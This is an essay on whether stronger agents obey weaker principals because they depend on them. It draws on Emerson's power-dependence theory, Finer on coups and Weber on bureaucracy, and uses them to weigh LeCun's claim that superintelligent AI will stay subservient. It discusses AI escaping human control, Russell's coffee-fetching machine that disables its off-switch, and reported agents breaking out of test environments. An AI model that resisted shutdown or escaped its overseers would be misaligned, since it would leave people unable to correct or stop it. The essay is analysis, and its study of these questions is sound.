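# Do the strong obey because they need the weak? Dependence as a basis of control, and whether advanced AI would lose it

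## Why stronger and cleverer people take orders from weaker ones

In most human institutions, the people who give the orders could not enforce them alone. An army holds more weapons than the ministers who command it. Surgeons know more medicine than the hospital board that hires them, and a company's engineers can often explain its product better than its chief executive can. Armies and experts usually accept direction from people who are weaker or know less, although armies sometimes overthrow governments and experts sometimes ignore their employers.

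One explanation is that the stronger party needs things the weaker party supplies. Soldiers need pay, fuel and a public that puts up with them. Experts need salaries, equipment and other people's work. This explanation matters to a current dispute about artificial intelligence (AI), in which one side argues that people could go on directing machines cleverer than themselves because clever staff already obey less clever people. If staff obey out of need, the comparison holds only for machines that need people.

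### Gorillas and staff

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) named the opposing worry the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Humans became more intelligent, and the future of gorillas now depends largely on what humans choose. Russell thinks that humans control other species because of their intelligence, so building something more intelligent puts that control in doubt. The problem, he writes, is "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains such machines. The last part of his book proposes a way to design machines so that humans keep both.

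Yann LeCun thinks the worry about advanced AI comes from confusing intelligence with dominance. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, was chief AI scientist at Meta when he set out this view in a 2023 post on X, described in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*. He has no doubt that machines will one day be more intelligent than humans in every domain humans can handle. But he says the smartest people do not rule the rest, and politicians and business leaders often make the decisions even though their staff are smarter. He argues that the drive to dominate comes from evolution in a social species and has nothing to do with intelligence. Humans will set the goals of AI systems, he says, and will have no reason to give them that drive. He concludes that engineers will build AI to resemble a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member",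 and that humans will remain the "apex species", meaning the one that sets the agenda.

He has repeated the argument many times with small changes. Maggie Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission* quotes another post in which he added military leaders to the list and asked why anyone should feel threatened by leading machines smarter than themselves. In January 2024, he emphasized design, telling TIME that AI systems "will be subservient to us" because "we set their goals". In March 2025, at a conference of the chipmaker Nvidia, he extended the claim to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. According to Entrepreneur's *'We're Going to Be Their Boss'*, he said "We're going to be their boss" and added that he likes working with people who are smarter than he is.

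LeCun has since left Meta to run his own company, but he holds his view as firmly as before. In February he told an audience that leaders should attract people smarter than themselves, since such people make them more productive, and that graduate students teach their professors more than their professors teach them (Panda, 2026, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*). In the autumn, *Fortune* asked him about a series of incidents in which AI agents had got out of their test environments, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). LeCun blamed the engineers. He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and the environments meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed.

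The staff examples do show that cleverness is not enough to put someone in charge. Any ministry or university department is a counterexample to the claim that the cleverer party always ends up in control, so people who move straight from "more intelligent" to "in control" have skipped a step.

### What the staff get from their leaders

If an adviser who is much cleverer than her minister stopped taking direction and tried to run the ministry's policy herself, she would lose her salary. Officials who used to act on her memos would ignore them, because they had been acting on the minister's signature. She would be as clever as before but could get almost nothing done. She may obey partly out of modesty or loyalty, but obeying would be sensible even if she had neither.

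LeCun himself gives a similar example in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation in which he and the Google executive James Manyika discuss whether AI will do science on its own. LeCun expects AI to work for a long time as a "staff of diligent research assistants", better than scientists at particular problems but still under their direction. He compares this to the relationship between a doctoral student and an adviser, except that the student is eventually meant to become autonomous. That is a large difference, since the adviser's direction then ends. He also says that university researchers, though freer than those in industry, still accept some direction because they have to raise money to pay their students and junior researchers. The money generally comes from a programme that the National Science Foundation or another agency has decided is important.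 The professor follows the programme because the laboratory cannot run without the grant, whether or not the agency's staff understand the research better than the professor does.

Two hypotheses fit the same facts. One is that superior ability does not threaten control. The other is that it does, but the abler party's need for the weaker one keeps that threat contained. Both predict an obedient adviser and a professor who writes grant proposals to fit the programme. Suppose, using an invented figure, that 95 in 100 advisers would obey under either hypothesis. Counting obedient advisers would then leave the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged, however many were counted. Cases in which the abler party does not need the weaker one could distinguish them.

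The gorillas look like such a case, since humans have never needed much from them. But gorillas also never gave humans orders, chose their goals or trained them, so their case differs from that of the staff in more than need. LeCun can fairly object that people are deliberately building AI, while gorillas did not build humans. That objection also weakens his own comparison, because no minister designed the adviser. A future AI might have no need of humans even though humans deliberately designed it. Neither case combines those two conditions, and the combination has no close human precedent.

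A weaker party can also have a hold over a stronger one if it can impose losses on it. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) lists LeCun's position among the hopes for a good shared future that do not depend on AI caring about people. He finds two sources of human leverage over an AI in that situation, which are the AI's need for what humans supply and the losses humans could impose on it if the two sides failed to agree. Soldiers are subject to both kinds of leverage, since a regiment that mutinies loses its pay and may also face a court martial or a loyal regiment. Pay therefore explains only part of their obedience, which is why the argument below includes the word "partly".

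### Principals, agents and control

Economists call the party that gives directions the *principal* and the party that acts for it the *agent*. The arrangement is meant to serve the principal. A government is the principal of its army, an employer is the principal of its staff, and the owners of an AI system would be its principals. An agent may be stronger than its principal, know more, or both.

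*Control* is the principal's ability to direct, correct or dismiss the agent even when the agent would prefer otherwise. The last condition matters most, because a minister cannot tell whether he controls an adviser who agrees with every instruction. He finds out when he rejects her favourite plan or asks for her resignation. Similarly, the owners of an AI system learn little from watching it do useful work that it has no reason to resist about what would happen if they tried to retrain it or shut it down against its own goals.

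*Self-sufficiency* is an AI's ability to keep running, maintain its hardware and pursue its goals with no human help. An AI that earned money online and rented its own servers would not be self-sufficient, because people would still be running the data centre, the power station and the chip factory. Mohseni uses a closely related measure, which he calls independence. It is the fraction of the AI's productivity that would survive if humans no longer received enough resources to keep up their labour, institutions and infrastructure. It ranges from 0, where the AI could do nothing without people, to 1, where it would lose nothing. Values in between are useful because an AI might stop needing human programmers long before it stopped needing human electricians. Mohseni names two developments that would end the dependence: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that can run the whole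 supply chain for computing.

Self-sufficiency in this sense means having no *dependence* on others, where dependence is roughly how much one party would lose if the other stopped supplying it.

### The argument from dependence

The reply to LeCun has three premises and a conclusion.

- **P1.** Stronger or cleverer agents accept control partly because they need their principals.
- **P2.** Advanced AI could cease to need the people who control it.
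- **P3.** Nothing else that restrains human agents is sure to restrain such an AI.
- **C.** So the human cases are weak evidence that AI would stay under control.

The evidence for P1 has to come from history and social science, but a list of obedient armies is not enough, for the reason already given. Cases in which an agent's need changed while its strength did not are more useful, such as an army that acquires its own businesses or an official who becomes rich. P1 gains support if obedience tends to weaken when need does, and loses support if agents with no need of their principals obey just as readily. LeCun's claim that most people don't want to rule is a rival explanation of the same obedience. P1 says that need partly explains obedience, and its importance depends on how large that part is. If need accounts for a tenth of human obedience, the human cases are still fairly good evidence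 and C is an overstatement. If need accounts for most of it, little is left to carry over to a machine.

P2 is a question for engineers and economists. It depends on what AI systems can already do without help, and on what it would take to mine, manufacture, generate power and make repairs with no people involved. P2 contains the word "could", so it sets no date. It would be false if AI always needed something that only humans can provide. Mohseni allows for this, noting that new tasks for humans may keep appearing, in which case the dependence need not end.

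P3 is the hardest premise to assess because it covers everything else that keeps people in line: fear of punishment, conscience, habit, loyalty to colleagues and lack of ambition. Each of these raises the question of whether an AI would have it and where it would come from. The relevant evidence concerns how reliably training gives a system the goals its makers intended, and how well people can monitor it and switch it off. In principle, a single restraint that was certain to carry over to AI would be enough to refute P3.

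LeCun's real disagreement is with P3. When he says that humans will set the goals of AI systems, or that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit", a phrase from the post that Harrison Dupré quotes, he is predicting what engineers will build. If he is right, people will keep control of AI, and the example of the politician's staff won't be needed to explain why. The example can't show that AI would obey even if engineers failed to build such drives reliably, because nobody engineered the staff to obey. Either way, the staff examples support LeCun's position less than he intends, and his prediction about design needs its own evidence.

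### How little the conclusion claims

Losing a reason to obey, as in C, is different from gaining a motive to rebel. An employee who inherits a fortune no longer needs her job, so her manager loses much of his control over her. She may resign, start turning down dull assignments, or carry on as before because she likes the work, but the inheritance alone is no reason to think she will try to seize the company. Independence can even weaken a motive to rebel. Mohseni cites Matthew Barnett for the view that an AI that doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them.

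Russell suggests another possible source of a motive. His example is a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will work out that it cannot succeed once someone has switched it off ("you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"), so disabling the off-switch becomes a subgoal. Money, computing power and knowledge are also useful for nearly any objective. Russell calls these instrumental goals, and he expects their pursuit to bring machines into conflict with people. LeCun's assurance that nobody will build a drive to dominate into AI does not answer this argument, because the machine would disable its off-switch just to fetch the coffee. Russell's remedy, which Mohseni also cites, is to build machines that aim at what humans prefer but are uncertain what that is. Such a machine would have a reason to let people correct it.

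The coffee machine would have a reason to avoid being switched off whether or not it was self-sufficient. If it relied on people for its electricity, it would also have a strong reason not to alienate them, and self-sufficiency would remove only that second reason. A reader can therefore accept C and still think that AI will be entirely peaceful, if Russell is wrong about instrumental goals or if his remedy works.

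C is a claim about how much one body of evidence is worth, and weak evidence that AI will stay under control is not evidence that it will escape. An AI might remain under control because its makers gave it good goals or because the off-switch works, and neither reason has anything to do with why soldiers obey. If C is right, someone as confident as LeCun would have to base that confidence on how people build and supervise machines, and very little of it on how ministers' advisers behave.

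## How being needed gives the weaker side power

P1 requires an explanation of how one party's need gives another party power. The sociologist Emerson (1962) offered one in *Power-Dependence Relations*, and later researchers tested it in the laboratory. He objected to colleagues who called a person or a group "powerful" without saying over whom. Someone who dominates one acquaintance may defer to another, so Emerson treated power as a property of the relation between two parties. He left skills, wealth and other personal traits out of the theory, which makes it useful for asking why clever people take orders.

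### Power as the other side's dependence

In Emerson's account, A depends on B when B can help or hinder something A wants. The dependence grows with how much A wants it. It shrinks as A finds it easier to get the same thing elsewhere, counting whatever it costs to go elsewhere. Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and then set power equal to dependence:

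power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The same equation also describes the second party's power over the first, so each can have a great deal of power over the other at once. In one of his examples, a builder needs a loan. The lender's power over her rises the more she wants the house and falls as other lenders become available.

Power in this sense is a potential that nobody can observe until A demands something B would rather not do. Emerson also admitted that he could give only the direction of the effects of desire and availability. He thought experiments would have to determine how the two combine.

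A party's *outside option* is the best it can get without the other party. *Dependence* here is the loss a party would still suffer after taking that option, because a single quantity is easier to calculate with. *Leverage* is the ability to change another party's conduct by withholding something it needs or by imposing a cost on it. A *sanction* is a cost that one party imposes on another for the other's conduct. Emerson's equation is mostly about withholding.

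Emerson calls the more dependent party the weaker one. By this definition, an army that needs its government more than the government needs it is the weaker of the two, even if it could quickly seize the capital. The side with fewer guns or less knowledge can therefore have more power if the other side is more dependent.

The sociologist Willard Waller had proposed a similar idea about courtship in 1938. His "principle of least interest" holds that whoever cares less about keeping a relationship going can set its terms. The Institute for Family Studies, in *Weak and Strong Links*, credits the sociologist Edward Ross with influencing Waller. Sprecher, Schmeeckle and Felmlee (2006), in *The principle of least interest*, followed 101 dating couples and found that partners who thought they were the more involved also thought they had less power. The study is mild support at best, because it relies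 on the couples' own impressions and feeling powerless might itself make a person feel more involved.

### An engineer and her firm

Suppose an engineer earns $200,000 a year and could earn $120,000 elsewhere. She would lose $80,000 a year by leaving. The firm gets $300,000 of value a year from her and could get $250,000 from a replacement at the same wage, so it would lose $50,000 a year if she left. She would lose $30,000 more than the firm, which gives the firm the advantage.

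The firm could use this advantage to cut her wage. At 185, with the replacement's terms unchanged, she and the firm would each lose 65 if she left. Karen Cook and Toshio Yamagishi later proposed that bargaining settles where the two sides depend on each other equally, which *Social Exchange Networks* (Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, 2016) calls equi-dependence theory. The firm might prefer to keep her wage at 200 and use its advantage to get more obedience instead. It could assign her a project she thinks is foolish, and if doing it bothers her no more than losing 15 would, she is no worse off than under the pay cut.

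Her intelligence matters here only if it changes one of these figures, even if she is far cleverer than the manager who hands out the projects. If it makes her harder to replace, so that the best replacement is worth 220, the firm would lose 80 and would no longer have the advantage. If other firms notice her talent, her outside option rises. A talent for chess, however great, would change neither figure.

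If another firm offered her 200 for work she likes just as much, she would lose nothing by leaving, so the first firm could no longer get her to do anything unpleasant by threatening to dismiss her. The firm would still lose 50 if she left, so she would have the advantage, even though she would be no cleverer than before the offer.

### Four ways to even things out

Emerson thought unequal relations were unstable, because the party with the advantage is tempted to use it and the other party then reacts. Sometimes the reaction is only to get used to the demands. The more dependent party changes its values until obeying hurts less, which Emerson called cost reduction, and the inequality stays where it was. He found exactly four changes that reduce the inequality itself. Invented figures show how each could even out the engineer's position:

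| Change | How it could happen to the engineer | She would lose | The firm would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | She starts at a disadvantage | 80 | 50 |
| The more dependent party wants the thing less | She learns to live cheaply, so losing the pay bothers her less | 50 | 50 |
| The more dependent party finds other sources | Another firm offers her 150 | 50 | 50 |
| The less dependent party comes to want more | The firm comes to value her work at 330 | 80 | 80 |
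| The less dependent party loses its other sources | Engineers organise, and the best replacement still available is worth 220 | 80 | 80 |

Emerson illustrated the first two with children and borrowers. A child whose only playmate has found a new friend may lose interest in playing together or find new friends too. Borrowers who face a single lender will welcome a second one. People usually give the less dependent party status to make it want more from the relationship. A group's most valued members are often the ones who could most easily join another group. Prestige keeps them in the group and requires little sacrifice from the others.

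The last change usually takes a coalition, and Emerson read Marx's appeal to the workers of the world as a call to form one. He also used coalitions to explain *legitimacy*, meaning wide acceptance that a party has the right to give orders, so that most people obey without being forced. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty backs the demand. If the dean used the same threats to make the professor polish his car, the faculty would side with the professor. On this view, the dean's authority comes from other people, who can withdraw it.

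### The difference and the total

The difference between the two losses doesn't show how large they are. If the engineer stood to lose 480 and the firm 450, the firm's advantage would still be 30, but each side would be reluctant to provoke the other. If neither stood to lose anything, the difference would be zero, and neither could gain anything from the other by threatening to leave. Emerson therefore also averaged the two dependences and called the result the cohesion of the relation, which is 65 for the engineer and her firm.

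Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint, absorption*, made this distinction central to the study of companies. They were revising resource dependence theory, which explains what organisations do by the outside resources they need. They thought the theory had become more of a metaphor than a basis for tests. Studying mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000, they found that mutual dependence drove mergers while power imbalance hindered them. On Gulati and Sytch's (2007) account of their reasoning, either condition gives a company a motive to absorb a partner that constrains it, but the more powerful partner will resist, and mutual dependence makes the weaker company better able to overcome that resistance.

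A large advantage can hurt the party that has it. Piskorski and Casciaro argue that when two sides need each other badly, quarrels over fairness make them trade less often and gain less when they do. Past a certain point, the more powerful side gets a bigger share of a much smaller total and would have done better as an equal. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 fit this prediction, although industries differ in many other ways that affect profits.

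The total can also mislead because it doesn't show how the losses are divided between the two sides. Losses of 80 and 50 average 65, but so do losses of 130 and 0. In the second case, one side is helpless and the other can leave freely. People would be the helpless side if they relied on an AI for everything and it needed nothing from them.

### What happened in the laboratory

Emerson's own paper reports two experiments on conformity. People conformed more to a group when they cared more about belonging to it, and less when other groups accepted them. These results are close to what P1 predicts about obedience.

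Cook and Emerson then tested the theory on bargaining. In their 1978 experiment, described by Neuhofer and colleagues, everyone in a network had the same number of trading partners, but the experimenters varied the value of the trades. All trades were equally valuable in the balanced networks, while in the unbalanced ones trades with the person at the centre were worth more than trades among the people around the edge. Differences in earnings between centre and edge shrank to a very low level in the balanced networks but persisted in the unbalanced ones.

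Cook and Emerson report that power affected how participants behaved even though they did not know which position they held or how much power it gave them. A person with good alternatives can turn down poor offers without knowing why better ones keep coming. Concern for fairness and commitments between regular partners both restrained people from using their power. Women formed stronger commitments than men when power was unequal.

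Cook, Emerson and two colleagues followed this in 1983 with a network of five positions, and their procedure became standard. The experimenters assigned people to positions at random and kept them there. Pairs exchanged offers over how to divide a fixed amount, and a pair that failed to agree in time got nothing. Each person could close only one deal per round. The experimenters restricted what participants knew about the network and one another's profits so that concerns about fairness wouldn't decide the outcome.

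Cook and her colleagues found that the most central position was not the most powerful. A line of five people shows how this can happen. The second and fourth people each have a neighbour at the end of the line who can deal only with them. If the person in the middle asks for too much, the second and fourth can deal with those neighbours instead and leave the middle person with nothing, so having two possible partners gives the middle person little power.

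Games with a veto player suggest how large such effects can be. No deal was possible without that player's agreement, and the others competed to be the veto player's partner. The veto player took an average of about 65 of the 100 points with three players, and 89 with seven to twelve. The veto player still needed a partner in the larger games, but could replace any particular one more easily.

The quality of the alternatives matters as well as their number. In *The value of exchange*, Linda Molm and colleagues found that a person's power over a partner rose with the value of what other partners offered, and that this effect was about as strong as that of having alternatives at all. Emerson's fourth change also occurred in the laboratory. In 1984 Cook and Mary Gillmore let the two weaker members of a three-person network combine against the stronger one. The weaker members did so more often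 when the imbalance was more severe, and the coalition and the stronger member then split the profits almost equally.

Equi-dependence theory has done badly at predicting exact outcomes. It came ninth when David Willer and Pamela Emanuelson compared ten theories of exchange in 2008, according to Neuhofer and colleagues, so the figure of 185 for the engineer's wage shouldn't be trusted much. The winning model starts from how likely each position is to end up without a deal, then adds how hard people resist poor terms. People are also weak in that model when they risk having no good alternative, which is the part P1 needs.

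The harder problem is how far these findings apply outside the bargaining games. Participants who disliked an offer could refuse it or look elsewhere, but they could not take the points without the other side's agreement.

### Punishing is different from withholding

Exchange theorists mostly left out punishment. According to Molm (1997), in *Punishment and coercion*, two of the founders, George Homans and Peter Blau, excluded it explicitly and Emerson did so implicitly. A better outside option frees a person from someone who can only withhold benefits, but it may not protect them from someone who can punish. The engineer with a second offer of 200 no longer has to fear dismissal, while a conscript with an equally good offer still has to fear prison if he deserts. One could stretch the definition of dependence to cover threats by saying that the victim "needs" the other party to hold back,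 but that would obscure this difference.

In years of laboratory experiments, Molm found that people rarely punished their partners, even when they had a strong incentive to, and gave up before punishment could change the partner's behaviour. *Dependence and risk* (1997) argues that people can use reward power without meaning to, because trading with someone else deprives the first partner. Punishment has to be deliberate, takes attention and skill, and risks both retaliation and the loss of whatever the partner still supplies. When the experimenters removed the risk of retaliation, people punished more and it worked better. Molm's theory covers only partners who can both reward and punish each other and who cannot escape the relation, so it may not apply to a quarrel between strangers.

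Sanctions might therefore still restrain an AI that needed nothing from people, if people could damage it and it could not retaliate.

### Caring, and believing oneself dependent

Emerson's definition is broad enough to include love. A parent wants something that only the child can give, so the child has power over the parent. This is true of most families, but it doesn't distinguish between treating someone well out of need and doing so out of care. If a perfect substitute appeared for everything the other party supplies, only a person who cared would still mind what became of that party. *Alignment*, the degree to which an AI's own goals include what people want, is like care in this respect, and an AI that had it would not lose it just by building its own power stations.

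Need can produce something like care over time. In *Commitment in exchange relations*, Lawler and Yoon argue that when people have a lot of power over each other, and roughly equal amounts, trading arouses good feelings. They argue that people then come to see the relation as a unit, give each other small gifts and stay even when better offers come along. Lawler and Yoon tested this in three laboratory experiments on people, who already have human emotions, so we shouldn't assume the same process would occur in a machine.

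Control can also rest on a mistaken belief about dependence. Suppose the engineer has the offer of 200 in her inbox but hasn't read it. She still thinks she would lose 80 by leaving, so she takes on the foolish project. The firm controls her only until she reads the offer. In the 1978 experiment, by contrast, people used power they did not know they had. An agent that wrongly believes it needs its principal may obey as well as one that really does, and the principal may be unable to tell which it has. The difference matters more if the agent is good at finding things out.

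### Needing this employer or needing somebody

An engineer with offers of 200 from ten firms does not depend on any one of them, but she may still depend on employers in general. If the most she could make without an employer is 10, she would lose nothing by leaving her present firm but 190 by leaving paid employment. Her outside option is therefore 200 when a single firm tries to direct her, and 10 when employers as a group do.

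For her manager, the relevant figure is zero. The firms could use the 190 as leverage only if they acted together, as in Emerson's coalition, but each has a reason to break ranks and hire her. An AI that could buy computing power from dozens of companies would be in a similar position. It would need people, perhaps badly, but its owners would have no hold over it. P2 concerns an AI ceasing to need "the people who control it", which could happen long before the AI was self-sufficient.

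### Slavery

Slaveholders needed the people they enslaved. A cotton planter would have lost his crop and most of his wealth if his enslaved workers had all vanished overnight. Yet they did not control him, and he could sell their children. One side's power therefore does not simply equal the other side's dependence on it.

Some of this fits Emerson's theory. The planter depended on his workers as a group, but he could often buy a replacement for any one of them. The workers also depended on him for food and shelter, because the law and armed patrols cut them off from other ways to live. Yet even a worker whose rare skills the planter could not replace usually could not bargain like the engineer, because the planter could use force.

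Suppose a planter gets 100 a year from the work of a skilled enslaved carpenter he could not replace. If the carpenter died or escaped, the planter would lose 100, so 100 measures the planter's dependence on him. If the carpenter refused to work and an overseer could force him back at a cost of 10, the refusal would cost the planter only 10. The carpenter's bargaining power depends on that smaller loss. This is consistent with Emerson's wording, which locates power in control over the things another party values, because slavery took that control away from the worker. But his equation assumes that whoever supplies a thing can also stop supplying it.

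Force did not remove all of the workers' leverage. CRInfo (2003), a reference site on conflict, notes that a whipped slave may return to work, or at least appear to comply "while the overseer is watching". Enslaved people slowed down, damaged tools and ran away, and masters sometimes offered small payments or privileges to get careful work that they could not easily supervise. During the American Civil War, hundreds of thousands of enslaved people fled to Union army lines. The planters needed them as much as before but could no longer stop them from leaving. This fits Molm's finding about retaliation, since slaveholders had arranged the law, patrols and gun ownership so that they could punish at little risk to themselves.

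So being needed gives one side leverage only if it can withhold what the other needs and cannot easily be replaced or coerced. This makes P1 harder to satisfy, because an agent that needs something its principal supplies might be strong enough to take it. If an AI still needed electricians but could hire others or frighten them into working, the electricians would have little say over what it did. Soldiers need pay, but they have the weapons to empty a treasury, so a government's control over them has to come partly from things an army cannot just seize.

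## What soldiers, officials and experts need from those they could overrule

An army that seizes a treasury gets the money in it but not a working tax office, which depends mostly on people who know how to collect taxes and others who are used to paying them. In *The Man on Horseback* (1962), the political scientist Samuel Finer attributed much of armies' obedience to needs like this, which weapons cannot easily meet.

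Finer thought people were wrong to assume that soldiers naturally obey civilians. In March 1962 alone, soldiers overthrew governments in Burma, Argentina and Syria. By his count, armed forces had intervened in politics since the First World War in more than half of the 79 states that existed by 1955.

Finer thought the puzzle was why armies ever obey, since he credited them with three political advantages over civilian bodies. The first is organisation. An army has a single chain of command, heavy penalties for disobedience and its own signals network, so units scattered across a country can act on one decision. Soldiers also live apart from civilians and learn to be loyal to one another. Companies have some of these features, but their staff can leave and face only weak penalties for indiscipline. The second advantage is symbolic, since people tend to associate soldiers with courage and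 self-sacrifice. This varies a good deal, and Finer notes that Egyptians before 1952 and the Chinese before 1949 despised the profession. The third is that armies own nearly all the effective weapons.

### Money and equipment

Soldiers depend on other people for their pay, food, fuel and ammunition. A mutinous army could seize existing stocks, but it would need others to replace them. If the treasury held three months of army pay, the mutineers could pay themselves for three months. Collecting more after that would require merchants who still traded and clerks who still kept the accounts. Looting probably works for longer in a country whose wealth comes from a mine or a port than in one that relies on people's skills.

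The sociologist Max Weber pointed out in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* that modern states had separated soldiers and officials from the tools of their work. A feudal vassal brought his own horse and armour and used his district's revenue to run it, so a king who dismissed him still faced an armed man with an income. A modern state owns its colonels' tanks and its tax inspectors' files, so those it dismisses lose the means of doing their job along with their salary. A surgeon who walks out of a hospital likewise keeps her skill but loses its operating theatre and nurses.

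The need for money and equipment gives a government a strong hold over any one colonel, because the rest of the army can take his tanks if he refuses to give them up. It gives the government much less of a hold over the whole officer corps, because if the officers all refuse, nobody is left to take the tanks. This need therefore explains the obedience of individual officers better than that of armies, and it explains even less about an army with its own businesses. It best explains the obedience of officials and experts, who have no weapons and couldn't seize next year's budget.

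### A right to rule

An army that wants to govern also needs legitimacy. For Finer, this means people recognise both that someone has a moral right to demand their obedience in certain matters and that they have a duty to obey.

He explains why this is worth having with the example of a village schoolmaster who can rely only on physical force. The schoolmaster has to drive to each child's house, drag the child out, beat one or two to make the others more compliant, and then force them all to sit and learn. The children defy him whenever they can and would like to get rid of him. Suppose there are 30 children and each takes a quarter of an hour to fetch. He would spend seven and a half hours a day fetching them, which is longer than most school days. If the children accept that he is the schoolmaster and that they ought to attend, he might have to fetch only one truant and could teach for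 the rest of the day, even though he is no stronger than before.

A junta with 100,000 soldiers in a country of 20 million has one soldier for every 200 people. A soldier guarding a post office can't guard anything else, and he may not be able to tell whether the clerks are sorting the letters properly. The junta therefore needs authority that most people will obey without being guarded. An AI would need such authority only if it needed many people to do things for it, which may or may not be the case.

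Rule by force also invites challenges from inside the army. If a general's only claim to govern is that he is the strongest, a colonel who thinks himself stronger has an equally good claim. Finer's example is Iraq, where soldiers carried out six successive coups between 1936 and 1941. He argues that juntas try to escape this by finding another basis for their rule. General Gürsel, who took power in Turkey in 1960, presented himself as a caretaker preparing the way for a lawful government. Nasser in Egypt and Franco in Spain held plebiscites. Once the public accepts a junta's right to rule, the junta can pursue the next plotters as rebels.

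The plebiscites are only modest evidence of how badly juntas need legitimacy, because a dictator can easily hold one and rig the result. The repeated coups are better evidence, but the next five may have happened because whatever made the first one possible, such as a divided officer corps, was still there.

Finer thought the lack of a title to rule hampered some armies more than others. He thought it was no serious handicap where few people cared about civil institutions, as in Haiti or the Congo when he was writing, but that it would cripple a military government in Britain or the United States, where almost everyone would regard such a government as a usurper. He called people's attachment to civil institutions political culture, and ranked countries by it. It is high where parties and unions are strong and numerous, where power changes hands in an orderly way and where people agree about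 who holds supreme authority.

The ranking is partly circular. A country with frequent coups can't have orderly transfers of power, so it ranks low partly by definition. The strength of parties and unions is a fairer test, because an observer can judge it without considering whether the army has intervened.

Legitimacy also involves both need and conscience. The schoolmaster needs his pupils to accept him, but they come to school because they think they should. Soldiers may respect a government for the same reason. Finer held that soldiers had to believe in civilian supremacy as well as be professional, disagreeing with Samuel Huntington, who saw professionalism as the decisive restraint. Only the need counts towards P1. Dependence restrains a general who would like to take over but expects the public to treat him as a usurper, but not one who would never consider it.

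### Ministers as amateurs

Officials can often outwit a minister, even though they usually can't overthrow one. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, Weber wrote that a political master facing trained officials is like a dilettante facing experts. The officials know the files and procedures, and they keep much of what they know secret. Weber's example was Frederick the Great of Prussia, an absolute monarch with one of the best armies in Europe. His decrees on abolishing serfdom came to nothing because his officials treated them as an amateur's passing ideas.

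Those officials could block a decree, but they could not expect anyone to follow one they issued themselves. A chief tax inspector, for example, may know far more tax law than her finance minister, but she can demand a company's accounts only because a statute gives her office that power. If she asked as a private citizen, the company would ignore her. She also needs parliament to vote the money for her staff's pay each year. When she pursues a large company and its owner complains to the newspapers, she needs the minister to defend her, since she has no voters of her own. She can hold up a proposal she dislikes with months of objections, but nobody would pay a tax rate she set herself.

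In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his early-1960s book on French bureaucracy, the French sociologist Michel Crozier described organisations that almost completely separated knowledge from authority. The people who made the decisions had no first-hand knowledge of the problems, and those who had it lacked the power to adjust or experiment. One of his cases was the Paris centre that processed postal cheques. Musselin's *Michel Crozier* (2024) adds that the staff who held the information had no interest in passing it on. Their superiors continued to make the decisions, but made them badly because they lacked this information.

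Public servants seem to think that legitimacy matters. *Perceptions of Organizational Authority* (1962) covers 76 of the 77 members of three public service organisations. It distinguishes formal authority, based on legitimacy and position, from functional authority, based on technical competence or skill in dealing with people. Members of all three organisations, and welfare workers especially, attached considerable importance to legitimacy. The two kinds of authority supported each other but also often competed. What people say about authority is weaker evidence than whose side they take in a dispute, but the answers fit the position of the tax inspector, whom people listen to because she is competent but obey because of her office.

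A minister's control over an official is also limited, because an official who expects a new minister within a year can simply wait. But she still needs some minister, and the next one will have been chosen through the same political process. So she can often avoid doing what a particular politician wants, but she remains under political control.

### Other people's work

*Cooperation* is the willing work that other people must do for an order or plan to be carried out. It includes more than obedience. Crozier describes the *grève du zèle*, a strike in which French public employees slow or paralyse their offices by following every rule to the letter. The strike works because rules cannot cover everything and managers rely on staff to fill the gaps.

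Finer thought that armies need help from civilians because they lack the skills to run anything but a simple society. Even military dictatorships relied on civilians. In March 1961, soldiers held 7 of the 16 cabinet posts in Iraq, 3 of 14 in Pakistan and 6 of 18 in Spain. All-officer cabinets were rare and did not last. General Odría of Peru formed one in 1948, with colonels in charge of public health, education and the treasury and a rear-admiral in charge of foreign relations. By 1950 he had replaced it with one of six officers and six civilians.

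Cabinet seats are a poor measure of power, since three officers in a cabinet of 14 may make every important decision. The figures show that dictators wanted civilian help, but not that civilians could have gained anything by refusing it.

The Allied occupation of Germany after 1945 is a better test of whether soldiers have the skills to govern, because the Allies had already won and most of the population was eager to cooperate. The occupying armies still had to bring in large numbers of specially trained civilian administrators. The US army had few specialists in law, finance, public health, transport and other fields, so it recruited civilians to supplement them. Finer quotes a contemporary account in which the list of American economic advisers read "like a Who's Who of American industry and finance". The armies did well at physical repairs but badly at political tasks. Replacing a broken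 water main was easier than choosing a suitable mayor, since everyone could agree on what a good water main was. However, these were foreign armies, and a German army would at least have known the country, so the case may exaggerate how helpless soldiers are at home.

Finer expected the weakness to matter much less in simple economies. Laos in his day had about one and a half million people, most of them subsistence farmers, and an army that wanted to run it had to provide little beyond order and communications. Some armies were better equipped than the civilians around them. Brazil's had set up telegraph stations and agricultural colonies, and Argentina's had built roads, schools and hospitals. Finer thought an army became weaker as the division of labour grew, because it had to persuade or force more specialists to work for it. Crozier saw something similar in large organisations. He wrote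 that standardisation seemed, paradoxically, to increase their dependence on "the indispensable human means", the people who do the work.

This argument is incomplete, because soldiers who need administrators do not necessarily need ministers. They could arrest the cabinet and keep the same civil servants working. In Pakistan, 11 civilians were willing to serve in a general's cabinet. The need for other people's cooperation protects an elected government only if those people would refuse to work for anyone who overthrew it. Whether they would refuse depends largely on who they think has the right to give them orders.

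Officials and workers in Germany refused to cooperate with a coup in March 1920. A brigade of rebel troops marched into Berlin, the government fled, and a right-wing official named Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. The regular army would not fire on the rebels, so no armed force stood in his way. But the trade unions called a general strike, and senior civil servants would not take his orders. Officials at the central bank refused to release money on his authority to pay his troops, even though he had armed men within walking distance. Kapp gave up after four days.

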